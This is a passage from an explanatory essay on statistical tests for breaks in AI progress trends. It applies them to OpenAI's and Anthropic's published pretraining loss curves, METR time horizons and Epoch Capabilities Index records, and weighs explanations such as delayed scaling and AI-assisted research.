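The usual way to fit either formula is to choose the constants that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one by this measure, because setting c to zero gives the single line. They almost always fit better, even without a real break, because a small bend can bring the line closer to later models' results that noise has shifted up or down. A better fit is therefore evidence of a break only if the improvement is larger than noise usually produces.

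Suppose there are 12 models, and the sum of squared errors is 60 with one line and 40 with two lines that meet at a date chosen in advance. An F-test divides the improvement per added constant by the noise that remains:

F = [(60 − 40) / 1] / [40 / (12 − 3)] = 4.5

The 1 is the number of added constants, and 12 − 3 is the number of models minus the number of constants in the longer formula. If there is no break and the errors are independent, F exceeds 5.12 only 5% of the time. Here adding the bend removed a third of the squared error, which gives an F of 4.5. Noise alone would produce an F at least that large about 6% of the time, so the bend narrowly misses the usual 5% standard.

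The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead adds a penalty for each constant:

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of models, S the sum of squared errors and k the number of constants. A lower value is better. In the example, BIC is 24.3 for one line and 21.9 for two, which points to a break. But if someone chose T by looking at the data, T is a fourth constant, and the value for two lines rises to 24.4, slightly worse than for one. BIC is also lenient with short series. Its penalty for an extra constant is 2.5 when there are 12 models, while the comparable threshold for a 5% test is about 3.84. BIC is the stricter of the two only with 47 or more models.

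A third method is to leave out some of the models, fit both formulas to the rest and see which predicts the missing scores better. A bend fitted to noise will usually make the predictions worse. For a suspected wall, the most relevant test is to predict later releases from earlier ones. This requires waiting for more releases after the apparent bend, because a second line fitted to only two or three models can have a very inaccurate slope and predict badly even if the break is real.

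### Searching for the break date

Few people choose the date of a suspected break before looking at the data. They notice a lull and test for a break where it begins, which amounts to trying many dates and keeping the most impressive one. The Quandt likelihood ratio test, also called the sup-F test, accounts for this search. It calculates F for every candidate date and compares the largest value with a higher threshold than a test of a single preselected date would use. Mikusheva (2007) explains in *Breaks and Cointegration*, a set of MIT course notes, that the statistic was known long before anyone worked out its distribution in 1993.

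The threshold for detecting a break rises with the share of the series searched. According to the table in Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, a test for a change in one constant at the 5% level needs a statistic of 8.68 when searching the middle 70% of a series and 9.71 when searching the middle 90%. If the date of the possible break is fixed in advance, the threshold is 3.84. Someone who used 3.84 while searching the middle 70% would wrongly detect a break in about 40% of long series that have none.

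These thresholds do not strictly apply to a change in slope over time. Hansen (2012) points out in *Structural Breaks* that the underlying theorem requires explanatory variables whose behaviour stays the same throughout the series, and a calendar date keeps rising. The remedy is to find the threshold by simulation. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (2026) generates many artificial series, each a straight line plus random noise, then searches each for its best break and records the largest F. If fewer than 5% of the artificial series reach an F as large as the largest in the real data, noise is an unlikely explanation. The line's slope and the amount of noise do not affect the result, so for evenly spaced observations the threshold depends only on how many there are. For AI models, the simulation should use their actual release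 dates.

Simulation can overturn a result that looked strong. Hansen tested a formula for US economic growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011 and found a break with a p-value of 0.008, meaning that noise should produce a break that large less than 1% of the time. A simulation based on the same data raised the p-value to 0.106. That series had about 200 observations, far more than any chart of leading AI models.

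A new wall would appear near the end of a series, where breaks are especially hard to find because a search normally excludes the newest 15% of the observations. Hansen describes a test designed for this case, which compares the newest errors with those in every earlier stretch of the same length. With three new models and nine older ones, there are only seven earlier stretches, even counting those that overlap. The newest stretch would have the largest errors about one time in eight by chance, so the test could not provide strong evidence.

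Even when a break is real, its date may be uncertain. An analysis posted on LessWrong fitted one line and two joined lines to the logarithms of METR's time horizons for record-setting models, and BIC favored the two lines, which indicated an acceleration. The analyst then repeated the fit thousands of times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the models. Half of the estimated break dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but the earliest 5% fell at the start of 2023 or before. The analyst leaned towards reasoning models as the explanation, but noted that OpenAI released o1-preview months after the estimated break. Timing is a poor guide to the cause when the dates vary this much. Leaving out models also can't show whether noise created the break, because each repetition keeps most of the same chance errors. Testing that would require fitting simulated series with no break.

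*TasteVal* (2026), which measured how efficiently AI models choose research experiments compared with human experts, searched more carefully for a break in the trend. A single line fitted the results poorly, with models in the middle of the period below it and those at both ends above it. The team tried a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side, and found one on 11 December 2025. To estimate the uncertainty in the new doubling time, the team repeated the analysis on randomly resampled data, choosing the break date afresh each time. Keeping the date fixed would have given a narrower interval of 2.3 to 4.8 months, because it ignores the uncertainty about when the trend changed.

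### How long a slowdown takes to show

A test that finds no bend is reassuring only if it would probably have found a real one. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 14 points a year, with individual models typically landing about 2 points above or below the trend. Progress then halves, to 7 points a year. The standard error of the new slope, which measures how far noise typically moves the estimate, is

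standard error = σ / √(sum of (t − t̄)²)

where σ is the noise per model (2 points), t is the date of each release since the change, and t̄ is the average of those dates. For releases at 0, 0.25 and 0.5 years, the sum is 0.125, so the standard error is 5.7 points a year. The slope has fallen by 7, which is only 1.2 standard errors. The table shows what happens as more models arrive at a similar pace. To pass a test at the 5% level, the squared statistic has to exceed 3.84 if the date was fixed in advance, or about 8.68 if someone searched for it.

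| New releases | Standard error | Fall in standard errors | Squared statistic | Chance of passing, fixed date | Chance of passing, searched date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 over half a year | 5.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 24% | 4% |
| 6 over a year | 2.4 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 83% | 49% |
| 9 over a year and a half | 1.4 | 5.1 | 26 | over 99% | 98% |

After a year, the expected result from six models easily passes the test if the date was named in advance, which makes it good evidence of a bend. If the date was found by searching the chart, the same result just misses the threshold and is inconclusive. The last column is rough because a slope break needs its own threshold and a search may find a higher value at a neighbouring date.

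The calculation also treats the old slope as known, which makes a slowdown look easier to detect than it is. But it lets the new line start at any height, which makes a slowdown look harder to detect if the two lines must meet. These simplifications roughly cancel. A full fit of joined lines, with 12 earlier models at the same spacing, would put the expected fall at 1.5 standard errors after three releases and 3.0 after six.

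Half a year of data should therefore change few people's views. Even with the date of the suspected bend fixed in advance, three releases would show no significant bend 76% of the time if the rate of progress had halved and 95% of the time if it had not. Finding no bend then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which is almost no evidence. After six releases the ratio is about 0.17, so the absence of a bend counts against a slowdown.

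Larger changes can be detected sooner. If progress stopped, the slope would fall by 14 points a year, or 2.5 standard errors after three releases. If progress doubled, the slope would rise by the same amount, which is twice the change a halving would cause. Speedups are therefore easier to detect than slowdowns of the same proportion, and a chart that shows a doubling may still be too noisy to show a halving.

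Ho and colleagues tested how quickly they could detect a doubling in the rate of progress from their capability scores. They simulated between 40 and 120 models a year, along with the benchmarks used to score them. With moderate noise, they detected the change within two to three months. Noise affected detection time more than anything else they varied, and an eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long on average.

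Part of that speed came from a lenient rule, which reported an acceleration whenever the new slope exceeded the old one by a set factor, without checking whether noise could explain the difference. In simulations with no acceleration, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Even if it caught every real acceleration, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely with an acceleration as without one. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

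Checking a chart after every release makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance to mistake noise for a bend. A threshold that gives a 5% chance of a false alarm on one test gives a higher chance of at least one over a year of repeated tests.

### Record-setters and related models

Charts of progress often include only models that beat every earlier one, which turns a steady trend into a staircase. If a model lands 4 points above the trend by luck, and the trend rises 14 points a year, average new models take about three and a half months to reach the same score. The chart shows no progress in that time, even though typical new models are still improving at the same rate.

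A chart that shows only record-setting models can also hide a slowdown, because it omits disappointing models and the time since the last record. A test of the records alone may find a steady trend even if the last record was set a year ago. Repeating the best score every month to fill the gap does not help, because those points all share one model's error and a standard test would treat them as independent evidence. It is safer to include every model from the leading developers, or at least to simulate how records would accumulate along a steady trend.

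In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest running since May 2024, participants try to train a small, 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Its results are all record times. A LessWrong commenter posted a summary, written by Google's Gemini, of a Quandt test on these results. According to the summary, the strongest break in the trend came at the twelfth record, when participants adopted a faster way of computing attention, the operation that lets a model relate one token to others. Each doubling of the record number went with a 43% cut in training time before the break and a 31% cut after it.

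The horizontal axis counts records, which the commenter noted arrived very unevenly, so this bend is not evidence of a slowdown over time. A run of small improvements in one busy week would flatten the curve even if training time was falling faster per month than before. The summary also gave no F value or threshold, so readers could not judge how strong the evidence was. The contest fixes the loss and rewards shorter training, so even a well-established break would concern how fast methods and software improve, not whether extra compute still lowers the loss.

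Products built on the same base model are not independent evidence. Suppose the six releases in the table were three pairs, and both models in each pair had the same error. The ordinary formula, which assumes independent errors, would still give a standard error of 2.4 for the slope. The true value would be 3.2, so the fall would be 2.2 standard errors instead of 2.9. Mikusheva notes that break tests need a correction when errors are correlated, but such corrections work poorly with so few models.

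The measurements behind each point can be correlated too. In METR's data, each AI system attempts each task several times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all of a system's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Running a system on the same tasks again therefore reduces the uncertainty in its score much less than running it on an equal number of new tasks would.

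### A bend in one unit can be a straight line in another

A quantity that doubles every year (1, 2, 4, 8) bends upwards on an ordinary axis and is straight on a logarithmic one. A quantity that goes up by one each year (1, 2, 3, 4) is straight on an ordinary axis but bends downwards on a logarithmic one, so someone counting doublings would report a slowdown. Both charts are accurate, but changing the scale can create or remove a bend, even though it never changes which model is better. The result of a test for a break therefore applies only to the unit on the axis.

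The scaling law implies that loss should be measured by the logarithm of the reducible loss. Using total loss instead creates a false bend. Under the made-up scaling law from the first section, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 20%, but the first cuts the total loss by 8.0% and the fifth by only 4.3%. Underestimating the irreducible loss causes a milder version of the same error.

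Capability scores have no such law to settle the choice. METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic axis, so going from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Its method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the shape from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but was close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

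A series of models that improved steadily would pass quickly through that flat stretch and then appear to slow down. The new curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a version of METR's method did on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Much of the improvement in prediction came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

But the published METR chart probably doesn't contain a large false bend of this kind. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's underlying ability and rescaled the estimates, the results were almost identical to METR's time horizons. The straight-line assumption seems to have smoothed over the flat stretch, so that METR's chart tracked general ability on these tasks better than it tracked time horizons in the strict sense. Nobody knows whether the pattern will continue. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and longer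 ones could bring new flat stretches that look like sudden progress or steep ones that look like a sudden wall.

The best way to avoid being misled by the unit is to choose it before seeing the results, then check whether the bend still appears in other reasonable units. *TasteVal* did a similar check on the horizontal axis by plotting its results against the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of the date. The trend still changed, at GPT-5.2. A general speed-up in AI progress would not by itself bend a chart of one ability against another, though it would bend a chart by date.

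### S-curves that look exponential

Someone may accept that progress has been exponential and still expect it to level off. A common model for this is the S-shaped logistic curve,

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and m the midpoint, when y reaches half the ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same as the exponential K × e^(r(t − m)).

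An S-curve falls below the exponential it initially follows only slowly. It is 6% lower four doubling times before the midpoint and 20% lower two doubling times before. If the quantity doubles every seven months, as METR first estimated for time horizons, a 20% shortfall means it is about ten weeks behind schedule, a delay that irregular release dates could easily hide. At the midpoint the S-curve has half the exponential's value, and one doubling time later it has a third. The ceiling is therefore hard to estimate from early data, but predictions made near the midpoint soon differ enough to tell the two curves apart.

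*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025. It put the curve's midpoint at 6 June 2025, so by this estimate growth had already begun to slow. The average squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

Ge and colleagues' comparison of their S-curve with METR's exponential is weaker than it looks. They chose their curve to minimise squared errors in raw time horizons, while METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms, so scoring both on raw horizons favours the S-curve. The S-curve also has three constants, one more than the exponential. Scoring on raw horizons gives most of the weight to the newest models, because a 10% error on a horizon of two hours counts 900 times as much as a 10% error on one of four minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge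 that the two fits are not directly comparable and that data alone cannot rule out either curve.

Later results did rule out this S-curve. It was past its midpoint, the point where a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling. The newest model in the fit had a horizon of less than three hours, so the ceiling could not be much above six. METR later measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An S-curve with a later midpoint and a higher ceiling could still fit, and that will remain true after every new record.

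Ge and colleagues also proposed that ability is the product of two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. They proved that a product of several staggered S-curves can keep growing rapidly until the last one passes its midpoint, because a new method takes off as an older one levels off. The trend could look nearly straight on a logarithmic axis even after base models had levelled off. Their fit put the midpoint for base models in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026, more than six months after the newest model in their data. The data included so few reasoning models, all released before that date, that the fit could hardly locate the reasoning midpoint.

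## Loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders argued about whether pretraining had hit a wall without knowing how the loss of any leading closed model compared with its predecessor's. OpenAI published losses for its models going back to GPT-3.5 on 22 November, and Anthropic responded with its own series on 4 December. In both series, loss barely changed for a time around 2024 and later fell again, so we can compare what the flat period seemed to show with what happened next.

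### OpenAI's thirteen models

Pachocki published the base-model loss of 13 models, meaning the loss after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out sample of its own source code. Private code is a sensible choice because the models are unlikely to have seen copies of it on the web. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives the first two losses in the table below, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the others.

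| OpenAI model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

Source code is repetitive, so these losses are low. GPT-4's loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra's to about 2.1. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only about 0.01 in the two years to o3. It stayed nearly flat until GPT-5.2, at the end of 2025. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored similarly to GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, so OpenAI took some time to return to that level even after the decline resumed.

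In the two-line fit by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, loss falls by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times the earlier rate of 0.022. METR gives a range of four to ten for the multiple, depending on how one fits the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The earlier slope is less certain than the later one. GPT-3.5 probably accounts for much of it, so a line that started at GPT-4 would be flatter and the multiple larger.

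The claim that there was a break of some size is much safer. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.141 below o3's. At 0.022 a year, a fall that large would have taken more than six years, but it took 19 months. GPT-4.5, the known exception during the flat years, was only about 0.03 below its neighbours.

The choice of unit did not create the bend either. A scaling law describes the reducible loss, which is the loss minus the lowest value it can reach. Nobody can calculate that here because, as Pachocki acknowledges, nobody knows how low the loss on this code can go. But whatever that minimum is, subtracting it leaves a smaller remainder for the later models, so each drop in loss is a larger fraction of what was left. Measured that way, the decline sped up by more than seven times.

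Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted OpenAI's unreleased model but prudently left it out of the fit. Companies usually release a model some time after they finish pretraining it, so including this one in the fit at a date before its release, when the others were plotted at their release dates, would make the recent decline look steeper than it was.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published losses for Claude models from the first onwards, including three that Anthropic had not released. The losses below come from 机器之心. One sentence in its article dates the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released it on 9 November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026.

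| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
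| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so only the slopes of their loss curves can be compared, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. Anthropic's lower losses, about a third of OpenAI's, therefore do not show that Claude is the better predictor. Slopes also depend on token length. If one company's tokens were twice as long as the other's, equally good models would have twice the loss per token, and that loss would fall twice as many points a year. The safest comparison is between each company's recent slope and its own earlier one.

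On that comparison, Anthropic's acceleration is much less obvious than OpenAI's. 机器之心 describes the curve as dropping sharply in 2026, but the drop looks milder when measured between endpoints. Loss fell by 0.063 in the 37 months between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, or 0.020 a year. It fell by 0.013 in the seven months between Mythos Preview in April and the release of Fable 5.2 in November, or 0.022 a year. The rate doubles, to 0.043 a year, only if the unreleased November model is the endpoint. Using that model brings back the dating problem, because Anthropic had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.238 in August, three months before it released Fable 5.2 at 0.237.

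A comparison of endpoints leaves out the models in between, and some of the 2026 decline may have come before Mythos Preview. Techkoll reports that METR concluded Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR said this was partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat beforehand, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

### Could the measurement have created the break?

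Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, doubts this but thinks it possible. Such an artifact could arise in several ways, and OpenAI could check each of them.

A change of tokenizer may distort the series. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to o200k with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the series may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it can cover the same code with fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. If it needed 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a larger improvement than the series shows.

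The switch could therefore have hidden some improvement during the flat years, but it came nearly two years too early to explain the fall. A later tokenizer would have had to split the same code into 19% more tokens to lower o3's 0.902 to 0.761 without any improvement in prediction. Bits per byte for all 13 models would show how much prediction improved.

OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is also small. Random error from a small sample matters less than one might expect, because every model predicts the same code and an unusually hard file raises all the losses together. Suppose the gap between two models' losses varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 1, and the test set is equivalent to 10,000 independent tokens. The standard error of the average gap is then 1/√10,000, or 0.01, which is much smaller than the fall of 0.141. Nearby tokens in a file are related, so the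 real set would need more than 10,000 tokens to give this precision, but still a plausible number. OpenAI could remove the doubt by publishing the size of the set and the losses for separate files.

A more serious possibility is that the test measures only one kind of progress. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to put in the training mix. A developer that raised the share of code would probably lower its loss on code more than on other text, and might even do slightly worse on history or law. That would be an improvement, but the curve would make the general improvement in pretraining look larger than it was. Measuring the same models' losses on several kinds of text would show whether this had happened.

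Training details can also change the loss without making the finished model better or worse. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that a developer could raise the measured loss by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives or testing on text in an unfamiliar format. None of these changes would necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement learning. Kaplan was describing how companies might get around a limit on loss, but the same changes would distort a historical series if a company made them for ordinary reasons. If OpenAI's base models from 2024 and 2025 skipped a final stage that later ones went through, part of the fall in loss would be spurious. OpenAI could test this by putting an old base model through the same final stage and measuring its loss again.

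METR has pointed out that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor its own capability index shows a matching break in early 2026, although it would have expected one if base-model loss reflects some aspects of intelligence. A sceptic could take this as a sign that the fall in loss is not real. On 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered another explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, such as in a long chain of reasoning, and getting better at this can raise test scores while base-model loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have improved more through lower loss in some years and more through better use of output tokens in others.

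METR published the idea as a research note, a format it describes as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. If the idea is right, tests that make a model answer without reasoning first should follow the loss more closely and show a break in 2026.

### AI-assisted research or delayed progress

An artifact might explain some of the fall in OpenAI's loss, but probably not all of it, particularly since Anthropic's loss fell in 2026 too. If most of the fall is real, OpenAI may have improved so suddenly because AI systems had become good enough to speed up the research that produces better models.

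The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic and concerns ability, not loss. A METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

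That estimate is uncertain. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it dropped to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even the highest estimate is far below the sevenfold change in OpenAI's loss, although speed-ups in test scores and in loss are not in the same units.

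In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong page, nostalgebraist questions whether AI assistance is needed to explain Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have helped OpenAI much. If AI assistance had caused the later speed-up, one might expect a leading company's scores to have sped up twice, but each company's did so only once. Perhaps Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

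This is a good reason not to assume that a doubling comes from AI assistance. But reinforcement learning cannot explain OpenAI's loss curve, because it happens after the base model is finished, so something in pretraining must have changed.

According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up using accumulated research and computing power. gw considers the failure common knowledge and points out that the break falls at about the time of Spud, an OpenAI base model from around March 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

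The timing of later models fits this too. gw guesses that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. On these figures, OpenAI had time for another large run, or for several that overlapped. gw treats this as the null hypothesis, without claiming to know that it happened, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

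The start of the break favours gw's account. If Spud's run took three or four months, OpenAI must have settled most of the recipe by the end of 2025. METR thought factors other than AI assistance had probably contributed more to Anthropic's acceleration at that time. AI may have contributed much more to the models that followed Spud.

Anthropic's loss curve is a rough control for OpenAI's. Anthropic's researchers also had capable AI assistants in 2026, but its loss had been stuck for less time and turned downwards less sharply, as one would expect if much of OpenAI's fall was catching up. The comparison is only suggestive, because Anthropic might have put its extra research effort into reinforcement learning.

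OpenAI could do much to settle the matter by publishing when it discovered each major improvement in its 2026 models. If most date from 2024 and 2025, progress was delayed. If most date from 2026 and AI agents found or tested them, the case for the AI-assisted explanation would be much stronger. Compute figures for each run would show how much of the improvement came from added compute and how much is left for either explanation to cover.

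Future losses may help outsiders tell whether OpenAI's progress in 2026 was mostly a catch-up or mainly due to AI assistance. Since GPT-4, the company's loss has fallen by an average of about 0.04 a year. If 2026 was mostly a catch-up, the decline should slow towards roughly that rate once OpenAI has used up its stock of improvements and spare compute. If AI assistance is the main cause, the decline is more likely to stay near 0.156 a year or get faster. A slowdown would be weaker evidence than a continued fast decline, because the loss might also be nearing its irreducible level.

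### What an observer could have known in 2025

In mid-2025, there was good reason to suspect a wall from OpenAI's loss curve. The loss of o3 was almost the same as that of GPT-4, released two years earlier. Anthropic's last three Sonnet models had identical losses, and the press had been reporting disappointing training runs for months.

But the flat line was weaker evidence than its number of points suggests. AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explained that most of OpenAI's models were modifications of one another, and that the company kept secret which models were based on which. It listed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as the recent base models, but not o1 or o3, whose losses are so close to GPT-4o's that they probably share its pretraining or something very similar. Three of the points may therefore record a single pretraining run. A new product based on GPT-4o could not show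 whether a bigger run would have lowered the loss.

The one model known to have used much more compute, GPT-4.5, used about ten times as much as GPT-4, and its loss was about 0.034 lower, ignoring any effect of the tokenizer. That is evidence against a complete wall. It is harder to say whether the loss fell as much as it should have, because that depends on the irreducible loss. Under the made-up law from the first section, in which a tenfold increase in compute removes 20% of the reducible loss, a fall of 0.034 is what we would expect if the irreducible loss were 0.74. If it were 0.50, the expected fall would be 0.082, and the actual fall was less than half that.

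An observer in 2025 could not have chosen between those values. OpenAI's unreleased model has since reached 0.732, so 0.74 was too high. Either GPT-4.5 gained less than this example law predicts, or loss on OpenAI's code falls more slowly with compute than the example assumes. Telling whether GPT-4.5 fell short would require a forecast that OpenAI made before training it.

People inside OpenAI knew more but may still have reached the wrong conclusion. If gw is right that the company tried to scale up and failed, they may have seen large runs finish above their predicted losses. An earlier section gave such a miss a likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of a wall, assuming that only one run in 20 misses when the scaling law holds. Several misses caused by the same unsolved fault would be little more evidence than a single miss. Results from a rival would have helped, but Anthropic did not share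 that its loss had fallen from 0.295 to 0.279 in the first half of 2024.

Outsiders in 2025 could reasonably have said that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, but they could not have known whether adding compute had stopped improving models or OpenAI had failed to use it well.

### Why the curves do not test the scaling law

Loss fell in 2026, so it had not settled permanently at its 2023–2025 level. The fall does not show that compute caused the improvement. The table shows how much more compute OpenAI would have needed to get from o3's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's under different values of the irreducible loss, assuming it kept one recipe and the example law held.

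| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible loss at o3 | Reducible loss at GPT-6.2 Astra | Increase in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.902 | 0.761 | 6× |
| 0.3 | 0.602 | 0.461 | 16× |
| 0.5 | 0.402 | 0.261 | 86× |
| 0.6 | 0.302 | 0.161 | 660× |

A sixfold increase in compute over 19 months would be ordinary, but a 660-fold increase would be impossible, so with the higher values most of the fall in loss must have come from better training recipes. The curve of loss by date would look the same even if the extra compute had not lowered the loss at all.

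There are signs that better training recipes produced much of the improvement. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity as Tenobrus called gains in compute efficiency one very large component of the acceleration in AI research and development. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, according to 机器之心. If Anthropic's loss keeps falling while its compute per run stays below a fixed ceiling, its curve will be even less useful for judging what happens when compute grows.

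Replotting the losses against training FLOP, as Raschka would like, would only partly help. Each point would still come from a different recipe, so a straight line could result from failing returns on compute combined with rapid improvement in methods. The plot would at least show whether compute was also flat in the years when the losses were flat, which is what gw's account mainly depends on.

The next flat stretch in a loss curve plotted by date may be due to a deliberate pause. According to 机器之心, Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to concentrate on alignment research and on protecting its models from theft. This delay would postpone the next fall in the curve, whether or not the scaling law still held.

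## What trends in capability scores have shown

OpenAI's base models barely improved at predicting text between 2023 and late 2025, yet its finished products improved faster than before. The clearest evidence of this faster improvement comes from two measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Growth in both sped up in 2024, and neither has shown a lasting slowdown.

### The frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index

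Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the highest score any model had reached on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by each date from December 2021 to December 2025. Only 17 of the 149 models in its data had set a record. Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet, and 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

The evidence for this break is good but not overwhelming. Fitting two lines gave a lower BIC than fitting one (47.0 against 50.4), even with a penalty for choosing the break date. Epoch's figures imply that adding the bend removed about 42% of the squared error, which gives an F statistic of about 10. The thresholds quoted earlier for a break whose date is chosen by searching the data were 8.68 to 9.71, though they apply only loosely to a change of slope in so short a series. When Epoch resampled its data,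 the 90% intervals were 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

That interval ends just before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Reasoning models could still have contributed to the break, because two connected lines can't show a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September, the best-fitting pair of lines would start rising faster some months earlier.

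A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data taken on 1 September 2026, fits separate lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allows for a jump in scores between the two groups. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year, and the non-reasoning line rises 6. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the non-reasoning line ends in February 2025 and can't be used to estimate how fast models would have improved since then without reasoning.

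The same data seemed for a while to show a slowdown. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and nearly three months later no model had beaten it, though the trend line had risen to 165.2. Two large jumps followed. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, against 169 for the previous record-holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published six days later, put GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2.

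The trend line gives 168.0 for that week, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so a score of 174 is just inside the upper end of the expected range. This is weak evidence of another acceleration. Record scores are partly due to luck, and Epoch's scores shift slightly as new results come in, so 174 may not be on exactly the same scale as the trend line.

### Acceleration in three measures out of four

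A good fit to past scores can mislead, so Epoch AI compared curves by how well they predicted scores they had not yet seen. Its study from April 2026 covered the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight candidate curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The procedure was:

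1. Fit each curve to the early models only.
2. Predict the scores of models released in the next six months and record the errors.
3. Add one more model to the early group and repeat.

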